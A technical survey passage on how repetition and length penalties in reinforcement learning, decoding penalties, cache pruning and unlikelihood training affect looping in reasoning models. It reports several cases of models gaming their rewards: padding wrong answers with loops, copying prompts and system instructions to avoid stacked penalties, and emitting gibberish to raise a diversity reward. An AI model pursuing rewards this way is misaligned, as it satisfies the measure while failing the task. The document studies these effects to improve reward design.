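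The size of the length reward may explain why 0.99 was not the best choice. At that setting, the penalty is at most 5 at any token, while a wrong answer can gain up to 10 by growing longer. Suppose the model is a quarter of the way to the limit and has no solution. If it stops, it gets −8.54. If it loops until three quarters of the limit and then stops, it gets −1.46 for the answer and about −5 for the repetition, so its total of −6.46 is still better than stopping early. With a factor of 0.999, the penalty approaches 50, and looping for that long never increases the total reward. Yeo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their remark that the length reward sometimes needs a stronger penalty to balance it.

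### What happens without the penalty

Rewards that pay for longer wrong answers have caused the same failure elsewhere. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained models to answer easy medical questions briefly and hard ones at greater length. They estimate difficulty from how often a model's rollouts are correct and how uncertain it is while writing them. For a correct answer to an easy question, the reward falls as the response gets longer. For a wrong answer to a hard question, it rises:

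$$R_{\text{length}} = \min\left(1,\ \rho\,\frac{L}{\bar L_{\text{hard}}} - 1\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response, $\bar L_{\text{hard}}$ is a running average of response lengths on hard questions, and $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 1, depending on the model's uncertainty. If $\rho$ is 1, a wrong answer of average length gets no bonus, and one twice as long gets the full bonus. But the average rises as responses get longer, so the model has to keep writing longer responses to get the same bonus.

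They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO until it stopped improving, then added the length reward. The table shows the model's average results on six medical tests, with and without Yeo and colleagues' n-gram penalty.

| Training of the Llama model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.72% | 410 |
| With the length reward, no repetition penalty | 13.26% | 1,024 |
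| With the length reward and repetition penalty | 55.59% | 64 |

Without the repetition penalty, the model repeated n-grams until it reached the 1,024-token limit. With the penalty, the length reward shortened responses as intended, to less than one-sixth of their length after ordinary GRPO, while accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

This is the largest effect of a repetition penalty in any of these studies, but the penalty removed an incentive to repeat that the length reward had created. Before that reward was introduced, the model from the ordinary GRPO stage answered in about 410 tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the same penalty would stop loops that began in earlier training.

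Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't need the penalty. With the length reward alone, it reached 54.99% accuracy with an average of 106 tokens. Rui and colleagues don't know why the two models differ. The contrast resembles the one in the mid-training experiments described earlier, where Llama's responses ran to the length limit while Qwen's stayed under control with the same reward. A model that already gives repetition a fairly high probability will produce more repetitive rollouts, so training has more chances to reinforce the ones that earn a high reward.

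*Gazal-R1* gives the same reason for its penalty: models began to repeat phrases when training rewarded length. Much of the evidence for repetition penalties comes from projects in which another part of the reward had encouraged repetition. A developer in that position could also change the length reward. *MiroMind-M1* is an exception because it didn't reward longer answers, but its test of the penalty didn't measure looping.

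### Phi-4-reasoning-plus, where greedy looping barely changed

Comparing two Microsoft models, Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, can show what happened to loops that were present before reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning learned to reason by imitating more than 1.4 million responses, mainly from OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a short period of GRPO on mathematics problems. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the reward penalised missing stop tokens and repetition.

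The main part of the reward depends on the answer and the length of the response, with a limit of 31,744 tokens.

| Rollout | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct, up to 25,600 tokens | 1.0 |
| Correct, close to the limit | falls to 0.5 |
| Wrong, almost no text | −1.0 |
| Wrong, 3,702 tokens or more | −0.5 |
| No stop token | −0.5 |
| Missing or malformed thinking block | −1.0 |

The repetition term counts the 5-grams that occur more than five times:

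$$R_{\text{rep}} = -\max\left(\frac{\text{number of 5-grams occurring more than 5 times}}{\text{number of 5-grams}},\ \frac{\text{count of the most frequent such 5-gram}}{\text{number of words}/5}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how much of the response is repetitive, and the second responds to a single short phrase that recurs very often. The final reward is $\frac{8}{13}$ of the main score plus $\frac{1}{13}$ of the repetition term.

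Pipis and colleagues tested both models on AIME problems and found that looping stayed roughly the same after this training. Many of these loops began after the model had found the answer.

One possible explanation is that the reward did too little to discourage loops, and the rewards for wrong answers partly support this. A rollout that never stops gets −0.5, which is the same as a finished wrong answer of 3,702 tokens or more and better than a very short one. When the model can't solve the problem, stopping therefore doesn't increase its reward, except through the repetition term.

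That term is small compared with the weighted gap between a correct answer and an unfinished one, which is 0.92. Suppose a response contains 10,000 words of ordinary reasoning followed by a 20-word sentence repeated 500 times. If the first fraction counts every occurrence of a 5-gram, it is about 0.5, and the weighted penalty is 0.04. If it counts each different 5-gram once, the second fraction is larger, at 0.125, and the weighted penalty is 0.01.

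But when the rollouts in a GRPO group differ only in whether they receive the repetition penalty, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, as with the missing-stop penalty. If all eight rollouts fail with a score of −0.5 and only one loops, the looping rollout's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.04 or 0.01.

A weak reward is an even poorer explanation for loops that follow a correct answer. The program overrides the score of any rollout without a stop token, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer and then loops to the limit scores −0.5 instead of the 1.0 it could have received by stopping. If such rollouts had been common in training, the reward would have strongly favoured stopping.

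Another possible explanation is the amount of training. Microsoft selected the version of the model from step 90, when it had trained on only about 6,000 problems. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was a tenth of the one Yeo and colleagues used and a twentieth of the one in *MiroMind-M1*. The training formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a token in a 31,000-token loop has about a sixth of the influence of a token in a 5,000-token response with the same advantage. *MiroMind-M1* avoids this by averaging over all tokens in the group.

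Still, the training raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 63.1% to 78.0% and made responses about 1.5 times as long across a range of reasoning tests. Since 90 small steps were enough to make these changes, they could presumably have reduced looping too if the rollouts had contained enough loops to learn from.

A repetition penalty acts only on text that the model produces during training, and that text may have contained few loops. GRPO samples its rollouts at random, and loops become rarer as the temperature rises. The technical report doesn't give the temperature of the training rollouts, but if it was near the 0.8 that Microsoft used for testing, most of the loops that appear under greedy decoding would have been absent.

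Even when a loop does appear and the penalty lowers its probability, greedy decoding may still produce it. Suppose each token in a 20-token cycle has a probability of 0.6, and training lowers this to 0.5 while every other token stays below 0.5. Random sampling becomes nearly 40 times less likely to complete the cycle, but greedy decoding still repeats it because each token in the cycle is still the most likely one.

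The share of rollouts that reached the limit rose during training, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation. The program received plenty of responses without a stop token, but these could have been long derivations, since the model was learning to write more and the technical report doesn't state how many were repetitive. Longer responses also create more opportunities to loop, so a small improvement at each step might not have shown in the totals.

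The available results can't separate these three explanations, because Pipis and colleagues compared two finished models that differ in everything the training changed. The explanation that loops are rare in sampled rollouts best fits the loops that follow a correct answer, where the reward was strong and the model learned quickly in other respects. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the training with some rollouts sampled at low temperature, where loops are common, and measuring looping under greedy decoding at intervals.

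## What stop and repetition penalties cost

A weak penalty may leave loops in place, as perhaps happened with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. A stronger one can make a model less accurate, because the rule that detects loops or long responses also penalises some good reasoning. The model may also learn ways of avoiding the penalty that are easier than solving the problem.

### Lost accuracy

The clearest measurement comes from *HAPO*, a Cornell paper that trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and a length reward between −1 and 1 depended on how the response's length compared with that of the shortest correct solution the model had found so far for that problem. One run also subtracted from the reward the share of the response's tokens in repeated 3-grams, with a weight of 1.0. The table gives accuracy in percent.

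| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 83.65 | 79.15 | 29.38 | 7,710 |
| Correctness only | 84.40 | 82.15 | 31.15 | 5,674 |
| Correctness and length | 79.08 | 81.05 | 26.56 | 3,937 |
| The same with the 3-gram penalty | 73.57 | 73.05 | 17.71 | 3,394 |
| Correctness and length, compared with the average correct solution | 74.46 | 74.90 | 18.33 | 3,523 |

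The 3-gram penalty shortened responses by a further 14% and cut accuracy by 5.5 points on GSM8K, 8 on MATH-500 and almost 9 on the AIME. The team suspects the penalty was too strong and suggests using longer n-grams and a lower weight.

Three-token sequences are short enough to recur often in useful text. Suppose a solution carries the expression $x^2 - 5x + 6$ through four lines, and the expression takes up 8 of the 12 tokens in each line. Two thirds of the solution then counts as repetition. Programs also reuse variable names and loop headers, tables repeat their column separators, and a careful proof restates a condition such as "n is a positive integer" wherever it matters. The easiest way for a model to reduce the penalty on such text is to leave out steps, which are most necessary on hard problems.

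A longer text also has more chances to reuse a 3-gram, so the penalty works partly as a second length penalty. The last row of the table suggests that this explains much of the lost accuracy. That run had no repetition penalty, but its length reward used the average length of earlier correct solutions instead of the shortest, which unexpectedly shortened responses more. It ended with nearly the same lengths and accuracy as the run with the 3-gram penalty. With one result per setting, the match could be a coincidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that penalizing reused formulas caused all of the loss.

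The team had designed the length reward so that a correct response always earned at least 0.3 and a wrong one at most 0, but the high weight on the repetition penalty removed that guarantee. Suppose a correct solution is 50% longer than the shortest known one, and 60% of its tokens lie in repeated 3-grams. It loses 0.7 for length and 0.6 for repetition, which leaves 1 − 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.3. A short wrong answer with 10% repetition gets −0.1. The team sampled two rollouts per problem, so if these were the two, GRPO would give the wrong answer an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1, the same as if the gap between their rewards were large. Any weight below 0.3 would have prevented this.

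Developers still penalize repeated short n-grams at full weight. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026), which trains a model to detect manipulated images and text, subtracts the share of repeated 3-grams from the reward with a coefficient of 1.0, while a valid format earns 0.2. A sound response in which 30% of the 3-grams are repeats would lose 0.3, more than it earns for a valid format.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared n-gram lengths more closely in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*. With 6-grams, their measure often counted LaTeX formatting as repetition, and with 15-grams it missed responses that kept making the same point. They settled on 10-grams and penalized a response only when a 10-gram recurred more than a set number of times. The next table shows how that threshold affected Qwen3-4B-Base, which they trained with this penalty and a reward for longer reasoning.

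| Repeats allowed before the penalty | Average of five mathematics tests | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reward nor penalty | 49.9 | 22.2 |
| 6 | 51.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| 15 | 51.5 | 22.4 |

The model trained with the strictest threshold scored lowest on the AIME, slightly below the model trained without either addition. Wang and colleagues suspect that this threshold penalized restated variables and connecting words such as "therefore". The differences are small, so they are weak evidence that 10 is the best threshold. The size of the penalty mattered less than the threshold. Doubling the penalty from 0.3 to 0.6 barely changed accuracy but shortened responses.

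### Guessing and stopping too soon

A missing-stop penalty can reinforce wrong answers simply because they finish, as the GRPO groups described earlier showed. A format reward can also reinforce wrong answers. For example, in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K answers, only 5% of which kept their worked reasoning, and then trained it with GRPO. A response earned 5 points for thinking tags, 5 for answer tags and 100 for a correct answer in the right place.

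At the first step, the model wrote 32 responses to a question about a girl's age. Most put a few meaningless words in the thinking block and then guessed a number. The table shows the rewards and the advantages calculated from them.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 29 wrong answers with both pairs of tags | 10 | −0.15 |
| One wrong answer with only the answer tags | 5 | −0.46 |
| One long attempt at a solution, wrong and without tags | 0 | −0.78 |
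| "could not solve the problem", then a lucky guess | 100 | +5.53 |

The long attempt gets five times as much negative advantage as a typical wrong guess, and the update strongly reinforces the lucky guess. This update does nothing to discourage the guessing that the model learned from its fine-tuning data, but later updates did. By step 118, the model consistently wrote out its reasoning and got the right answer, because worked solutions are correct more often and 100 points far outweigh 10. A format reward is therefore less likely to entrench guessing if it is small and the model sometimes solves the problem properly.

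A length penalty applied too early can keep a model from solving a problem by writing out the intermediate steps. Tsilivis and colleagues showed this with small transformers trained to compute parity, here the product of 15 numbers that are each 1 or −1. In the training data, 10% of the examples gave the running product after every number, 10% skipped every second intermediate result, and 80% gave only the answer. The models quickly learned the full method, took much longer to learn the one with skipped steps, and could only guess when they answered immediately.

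Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning after either 5,000 or 50,000 steps of next-token training. With a reward for correct answers alone, both versions learned the task. In a second experiment, they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, equal to 0.4 times the response length divided by 15. The 50,000-step version became accurate and wrote short responses, but training failed for the 5,000-step version. The researchers explain that the 5,000-step version had not yet learned the method with skipped steps.

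The average rewards show how valuable that method is. They exclude the stop token and are based on the assumption that a model that hasn't learned a method is right half the time.

| Response | Tokens | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Skipped steps, learned | 8 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Skipped steps, not yet learned | 8 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
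| Immediate guess | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Once a model has learned to skip steps, doing so gets the most reward. Before that, its only reliable method is the full one, which is the longest, and the penalty cuts that method's reward advantage over guessing from 0.50 to 0.13. With the penalty, the full method has to be right more than 87% of the time to get more reward than a guess, compared with 50% without it. The full method still has the higher average reward if the model carries it out perfectly, so the table only partly explains the failure. The experiment also used tiny models and only one penalty strength.

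It suggests waiting until a model can solve problems at the desired length before penalizing longer responses. The staged limits that helped mid-trained Llama models began strict and loosened later, which seems to conflict with this advice. However, those limits did not penalize correct solutions that fit within 2,048 tokens, whereas the parity penalty applied to every token. The Llama models had also been trained on worked mathematics during mid-training.

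A length reward can reduce accuracy in larger models too. *HAPO* trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model that already reasoned fairly concisely, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 40.10% with the correctness reward alone and 31.15% with the length reward added. The length reward gives 0 to a wrong answer shorter than the best known solution and a negative amount to a longer one. This was meant to leave room for short, exploratory attempts, but when both rollouts are wrong and at least one exceeds that length, the update favours the shorter one.

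Leaving truncated rollouts out of training can limit the pressure to stop early. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, combine this with DAPO's gradual length penalty to train Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. A response that finishes just below the token limit then gets the largest length penalty, while a loop that runs past the limit is left out and gets none.

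### Less checking

Semantic loops consist largely of second thoughts, so a developer might penalize the words that introduce them. Kojic and colleagues penalized such words to keep a model from reasoning at length in its visible answers, rather than to prevent loops. They released two versions of Mellum 2, an Instruct model that should answer directly and a Thinking model that reasons first. The problem appeared in the Instruct model during an early reinforcement learning run. In one response about numbers with 15 divisors, it repeatedly interrupted itself with "Wait" to propose cases it had missed.

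The penalty counts words and phrases such as "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me think". It multiplies the reward of a correct response by a factor that shrinks in three steps as the count rises. Near the end of training, mathematics responses averaged 7.3 of these without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

Much of this twelvefold drop came from shorter responses. The rate per 1,000 characters fell from 0.75 to 0.21, a factor of about 3.6. Dividing the counts by these rates gives average lengths of roughly 9,700 characters without the penalty and 2,900 with it. The counts also don't measure how much checking disappeared, since a model can verify a result without writing "wait", and vice versa.

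Kojic and colleagues penalized words such as "wait" only in tasks where they aren't a legitimate part of the output. They exempted the Thinking model's mathematics and reasoning tasks, where noticing a mistake and going back is part of the work. If a model writes "wait" just before it corrects an error, penalizing the word lowers the reward for the correction.

Multiplying the reward is also safer than subtracting from it. If a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, multiplying by any positive factor still leaves the correct response with the higher reward, which the *HAPO* penalty did not guarantee. Because the Mellum penalty applies only to correct responses, it adds no incentive to give up on a problem the model can't solve.

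Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and rewarded models for thinking longer. They argue that a model has to try more ideas to solve hard problems, but that long responses are rare because the model has a chance of stopping at every token.

The length term applies only to wrong answers. The target length for each problem is somewhat longer than the untrained model's response. A wrong answer below the target loses reward in proportion to the shortfall, so one that is 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1. Extra length beyond the target does not increase the reward. Correct answers keep their full reward at any length, so a model that can solve a problem briefly has no reason to pad its solution.

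A model could still reach the target by repeating itself, and this happened in training with the length term alone. Responses became extremely long, and their share of distinct 10-grams fell sharply. The repetition penalty guards against this by subtracting more reward than padding adds. With the standard settings and the formulas as printed, filling a 3,000-token shortfall with a verbatim loop incurs a penalty of 0.36, for a net loss of 0.26. The length reward of Yeo and colleagues, described earlier, gave wrong answers far more reward for added length.

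Without the length term, the repetition penalty kept the text varied but the responses short. Combining the two worked best. Together they raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on five mathematics tests from 49.4% to 53.8% with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. With GRPO, the average rose from 43.6% to 46.9%, but the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 18.7% to 16.4%.

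The extra text seems to have contained real exploration. Another language model, Claude 3.7, counted 121 instances of backtracking in the responses, compared with 103 without the two terms. In 40 AIME samples, it also found slightly longer chains of steps and more branching. These differences are modest and rely on one model's assessment of another.

The protection against padding has limits. When Wang and colleagues raised the target length by 8,000 tokens at once, the model couldn't reason for that long and fell into repetition. With increases of 100 or 500 tokens, length and accuracy grew steadily.

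### Loops in new words

An n-gram penalty can reinforce semantic loops because it doesn't detect them. Suppose all eight rollouts in a GRPO group fail. Four repeat one sentence exactly, and four keep returning to the same idea with new wording. If the penalty applies only to the verbatim loops, they get an advantage of −1 and the semantic loops get +1. The update then makes the semantic loops more probable, even though they also failed.

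Many verbatim loops in reasoning models begin as semantic loops, so a penalty could prevent the exact repetition while the model keeps repeating the same ideas in different words. N-gram measures would then show an improvement even though the model was still looping. None of the studies discussed here counted semantic loops before and after adding such a penalty, so the size of this effect is unknown. A drop in verbatim repetition is better evidence that the model loops less if the share of truncated responses also falls.

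Comparing meanings instead of exact words can catch some of these loops. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) finds the most similar earlier sentence for each sentence in a chain of thought and penalizes the new one if it is redundant. It also adds an n-gram penalty that applies only above a threshold. But a good check often resembles what it checks. A model that confirms 17 times 6 by a second method ends with nearly the same sentence as before, so a similarity-based penalty may apply even though the confirmation is useful.

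A language model can also judge whether the reasoning goes in circles. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that gives partial credit for good steps, which creates an incentive to repeat steps that have already earned it. The program therefore subtracts 0.3 if the judge finds a loop and the final answer isn't exactly right, and 0.5 if the response has no boxed answer.

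Stop and repetition penalties can't push the total score below 0, so they affect only responses that would otherwise score above 0. A response with no correct steps scores 0 whether it loops or not. A loop that runs to the token limit without a boxed answer also scores 0 unless its steps earned more than 0.8. The penalties are enough to stop a model from collecting partial credit by repetition, but they do little to discourage looping on problems where the model makes no progress.

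Combining several penalties can also push a model towards text that only seems safe. *RLNVR* (2025), which trains models on unverified real-world feedback, used separate penalties for copying, low diversity, repetition, suspicious patterns and empty responses. Together these could total −2.8, while good responses typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began to copy its prompts, then its system instructions, then any familiar text, because copying incurred one penalty while an original response risked several.

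The developers cut the penalties by 60% to 75%, which reduced the worst case to −0.85 and restored the balance. They recommend limiting the combined penalties to half of a typical positive reward. Their revised system exceeds this limit, since half of even a 0.8 reward is only 0.4, so the limit is best treated as a rough guide.

### Gibberish and readability

Random text contains very little repetition. The usual response-level penalty, for a response with $U$ distinct n-grams out of $N$, can be rewritten as

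$$-\lambda\left(1-\frac{U}{N}\right) = \lambda\,\frac{U}{N} - \lambda$$

In GRPO, penalizing the repeated share of a response is the same as rewarding the distinct share. The two rewards differ only by the constant $-\lambda$, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Random characters increase the distinct share, and so the reward, as easily as a new idea does.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded the number of distinct n-grams directly, the number rose sharply at first. Then the model began to write random characters and irrelevant LaTeX symbols, and its accuracy dropped significantly. Rewarding the number encourages nonsense more than rewarding the share of n-grams that are distinct, because a model can also raise the share by writing less. A threshold weakens the incentive further, since new n-grams earn nothing extra once a response is below it.

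A similar problem can occur outside reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) tested adding a penalty for repeated tokens to ordinary next-token training. The model repeated fewer tokens, but it did so by switching to rare words, which made the text less coherent. The paper promotes an alternative to such penalties, and it tested a penalty on single tokens, which are hard to avoid repeating. Penalizing repeats of longer n-grams should create less pressure to choose strange words.

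Given these two results, a strong repetition penalty could plausibly make a chain of thought harder to read. But neither result comes from a moderate n-gram penalty in the reward, which is the kind most developers use. Studies of those penalties mainly report accuracy, length and repetition, which don't measure whether a person can still follow the reasoning.

*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), a practitioner's training log, describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes programs to solve ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. After about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model began to repeat text until it reached the 1,024-token limit. The practitioner added a repetition penalty and then saw gibberish in the output.

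That penalty applied to decoding during the rollouts and was not part of the reward. Its values were 1.05 and 1.02, which is consistent with a decoding penalty where 1 means no change. The next steps listed in the log also include replacing it with another generation setting and, separately, adding a penalty for repeated n-grams to the reward.

A decoding penalty on repeated tokens is especially awkward for code, which has to reuse names, brackets and indentation. Suppose the right token has a score of 20 and has already appeared. A penalty of 1.05 lowers its score to about 19.05, which cuts its odds against a token that hasn't appeared by a factor of 2.6. One wrong bracket or variable name can spoil the rest of a program, which fits the practitioner's impression that the model got some token wrong and then lost track of what it was doing.

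The log doesn't show whether the penalty caused the gibberish, though. Training had already collapsed without it, and all the later experiments used it, so they can't isolate its effect. Simplifying the reward didn't help, and strengthening the term that keeps the model close to its starting point only delayed the truncated responses. Some combinations of the penalty and training on truncated responses prevented the collapse, but the reward then stopped improving.

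## Remedies outside reinforcement learning

Reward penalties require a training run and can reduce accuracy. A developer can instead intervene while the model generates text, or train the model against repetition without rewards.

### Penalties on tokens already used

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the decoding repetition penalty because of a problem with factual questions. When the question is the capital of Australia, a good model gives "Canberra" the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling sometimes picks a wrong city. Greedy decoding avoids that mistake but tends to loop. They therefore kept greedy decoding and lowered the scores of tokens the model had already written. If $g$ is the set of those tokens and $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability becomes

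$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(z_i/(T\,\theta_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(z_j/(T\,\theta_j)\big)}, \qquad \theta_i = \begin{cases}\theta & i \in g\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They found that a $\theta$ of about 1.2 balanced truthfulness and variety well, but only if the model's probabilities were already reliable.

Suppose the token that would continue a loop has a score of 14, and the only alternative, which has not appeared yet, has a score of 12. At temperature 1, the loop continues with probability 88%. A repetition penalty of 1.2 lowers the loop token's score to 11.7, so the probability falls to 42% and greedy decoding picks the alternative. But if the alternative has also appeared earlier in the response, the penalty lowers its score to 10. The loop then continues with probability 84%, and greedy decoding stays in it.

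When every plausible token has already appeared and has a positive score, a repetition penalty of 1.2 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2. This is a serious weakness in a long chain of thought, where most common words appear early.

The penalty also lowers high scores more than low ones. Dividing by 1.2 takes 3.3 points off a score of 20 but only 1 point off a score of 6. The original formula divides negative scores too, which makes those tokens more likely, since −6 becomes −5. The usual version now multiplies negative scores instead, so that they also fall.

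Presence and frequency penalties avoid both problems by subtracting from the score. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula for a token that the model has already written $c_j$ times:

$$z_j \;\to\; z_j - c_j\,\alpha_{\text{frequency}} - \mathbf{1}[c_j>0]\,\alpha_{\text{presence}}$$

The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once from the score of any token that has already appeared, while the frequency penalty grows with each use. OpenAI suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 for mild repetition and up to 2 to suppress it strongly, but warns that high values can noticeably lower quality. N-gram blocking rules out any token that would complete a repeated n-gram and leaves other tokens' scores unchanged. The table shows what each method does to a token with a score of 14.

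| Method | Score after 1 use | Score after 50 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Presence penalty of 1.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5 | 13.5 | −11 |
| 4-gram blocking | 14, unless it completes a repeated 4-gram | 14, unless it completes a repeated 4-gram |

A frequency penalty eventually breaks any verbatim loop, because each copy further lowers the scores of the looping tokens. In a long response, though, it makes commas, digits and the word "the" almost unusable. N-gram blocking prevents long verbatim loops entirely, but it also removes repetition that is natural in human writing. With 4-gram blocking, for example, a model can write a four-token name only once. Blocking still allows a model to make the same point endlessly in new words.

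All the score penalties favour the stop token, because it has not yet appeared in the response. If it were the rival in the example above, the penalty would raise its probability from 12% to 58%. The stop token can lose this advantage in a conversation with several turns if the software also counts tokens in the prompt, because it then penalises the stop token for having ended earlier turns.

For over-generation, a more direct option is to raise the stop token's score. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents a setting that raises it exponentially after a chosen length. In its example, GPT-2 continues a message about an e-book with a limit of 30 tokens. Without the setting, the limit cuts the text off one word into a new sentence. With a growth factor of 1.01 starting at token 15, the text stops at the end of the previous sentence, but with a factor of 1.6 it breaks off after the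 word "which". The setting depends only on length, so it can also end a response before the model reaches an answer.

### What developers recommend for reasoning models

Alibaba's Qwen team publishes recommended sampling settings for Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model from February 2026. For general tasks with reasoning on, it recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a presence penalty of 1.5. For precise coding, it recommends a temperature of 0.6 and no presence penalty, which makes sense because code has to reuse names and symbols. In every case, it recommends a repetition penalty of 1.0, which turns that penalty off.

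According to the same page, the presence penalty can be set as high as 2 to reduce "endless repetitions", but raising it occasionally causes the model to mix languages and slightly lowers its performance. A likely reason for the mixing is that, after thousands of tokens of English, many of the plausible words not yet used belong to other languages.

These recommendations vary between models. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights*, a hosting company's copy of the page for the newer Qwen3.6-27B, recommends a presence penalty of 0 for general reasoning. The newer model may loop less because it was trained better or because it is much larger.

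A high temperature works best before a loop is established. Once self-reinforcement has pushed the looping tokens close to probability 1, a temperature high enough to break the loop also damages ordinary text. The table compares a looping token at 99.99% with an ordinary correct token at 90%, assuming that 1,000 other tokens share the remaining probability equally in each case.

| Temperature | Ordinary correct token | Looping token | Chance of completing a 20-token cycle |
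|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 66% | 99.85% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 97.9% | 65% |

At temperature 1.2, the model picks the wrong token a third of the time in ordinary text, but the loop still almost always completes another cycle. Adding Qwen's presence penalty of 1.5 at temperature 1 lowers the chance of completing the cycle only from 99.8% to 99.1%, even if none of the other tokens has appeared before.

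Decoding settings may also fail because the model repeats actions rather than exact words. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a user complained that the model would finish a large file and then start over with a different approach, or call the same tool with the same inputs dozens of times. The recommended settings didn't help. A repetition penalty of 1.1 and a temperature of 0.4 seemed stable until the context reached about 30,000 tokens. This is one user's experience, but a penalty on single tokens would probably miss this kind of semantic loop.

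### Deleting the loop from the stored context

If earlier copies make the next copy more likely, another remedy is to stop the model from attending to them. As a model writes, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token in the KV cache, and later steps use them for attention. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) detects a loop during generation and deletes the repeating passage from the cache. The repeated text remains in the output, but the model can no longer attend to it.

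The detector examines the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct
- the text compresses to less than 12% of its original size
- the model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for more than six tokens in a row

LoopGuard intervenes if at least two of these conditions hold and there is further evidence that the repetition is persistent. It then keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text outside the loop. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps less of the recent text the next time.

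The researchers tested two small models with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. They wrote prompts to provoke loops and called the benchmark LoopBench, though it is unrelated to the LoopBench by Duan and colleagues. In one set of prompts, the model has to produce strictly formatted data from long news articles. In the other, it has to draft a text, correct it, expand it and repeat the process.

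| Prompts | Model | Looping, ordinary cache | Looping, LoopGuard | Average tokens, ordinary cache | Average tokens, LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% | 2,495 | 1,326 |
| Data extraction | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% | 2,498 | 1,382 |
| Draft and repeat | Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% | 2,379 | 1,412 |
| Draft and repeat | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% | 2,479 | 1,457 |

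Timing was important. A version that deleted text throughout generation still looped in 79.8% of cases, even though it intervened more often than the full method (an average of 12.5 times per response, compared with 4.8). The full method usually intervened between tokens 800 and 1,300. H2O, a memory-saving method that keeps the tokens with the most attention, made looping slightly more common on the draft-and-repeat prompts, probably because the copies in a loop attract so much attention.

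These results support Duan and colleagues' proposal that attention to the copies in the context sustains a loop. But deleting the copies doesn't remove the tendency to loop, since a typical response needed several interventions.

The near-total success partly reflects how looping was measured. A response counts as looping only if it runs almost to the limit with few distinct tokens and high compressibility, and LoopGuard uses the same two signs, with the same thresholds, to detect loops. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss repetition in varied wording. They also don't report whether the loop-provoking tasks ended with correct results, and the draft-and-repeat prompts include no instruction to stop. On a separate test of questions that require several facts, LoopGuard scored 53.6 against 50.5 for the ordinary cache, so it did no visible harm there.

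### Early training methods

Training can change the probabilities themselves. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that ordinary next-token training produces models that give too much probability to repeats and frequent words. One reason they gave is that this training pays little attention to which token ranks first, and greedy decoding depends entirely on that. Their "unlikelihood" loss adds a term that directly lowers the probability of tokens the model has already seen in the text. If $x_t$ is the correct next token and $C^t$ is the set of all other tokens that have appeared so far, the loss is

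$$L_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{c\in C^t}\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. With $\alpha = 1$, the second term adds 2.3 to the loss when the model gives a wrong repeated token a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when the probability is 0.1.

Token-level unlikelihood training uses only human text, which rarely contains loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage in which the model continues a text for 100 tokens with greedy decoding. Each token that is part of a repeated n-gram incurs a loss of $-\log(1-p(x_t))$. After 1,500 updates, half of them on such continuations, the share of duplicated 4-grams in GPT-2's greedy output fell from 50.6% to 4.2%.

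The second stage resembles reinforcement learning with a token-level repetition penalty because the model learns from its own text. But it does not require checking answers, and it uses greedy decoding to find loops that randomly sampled rollouts may miss.

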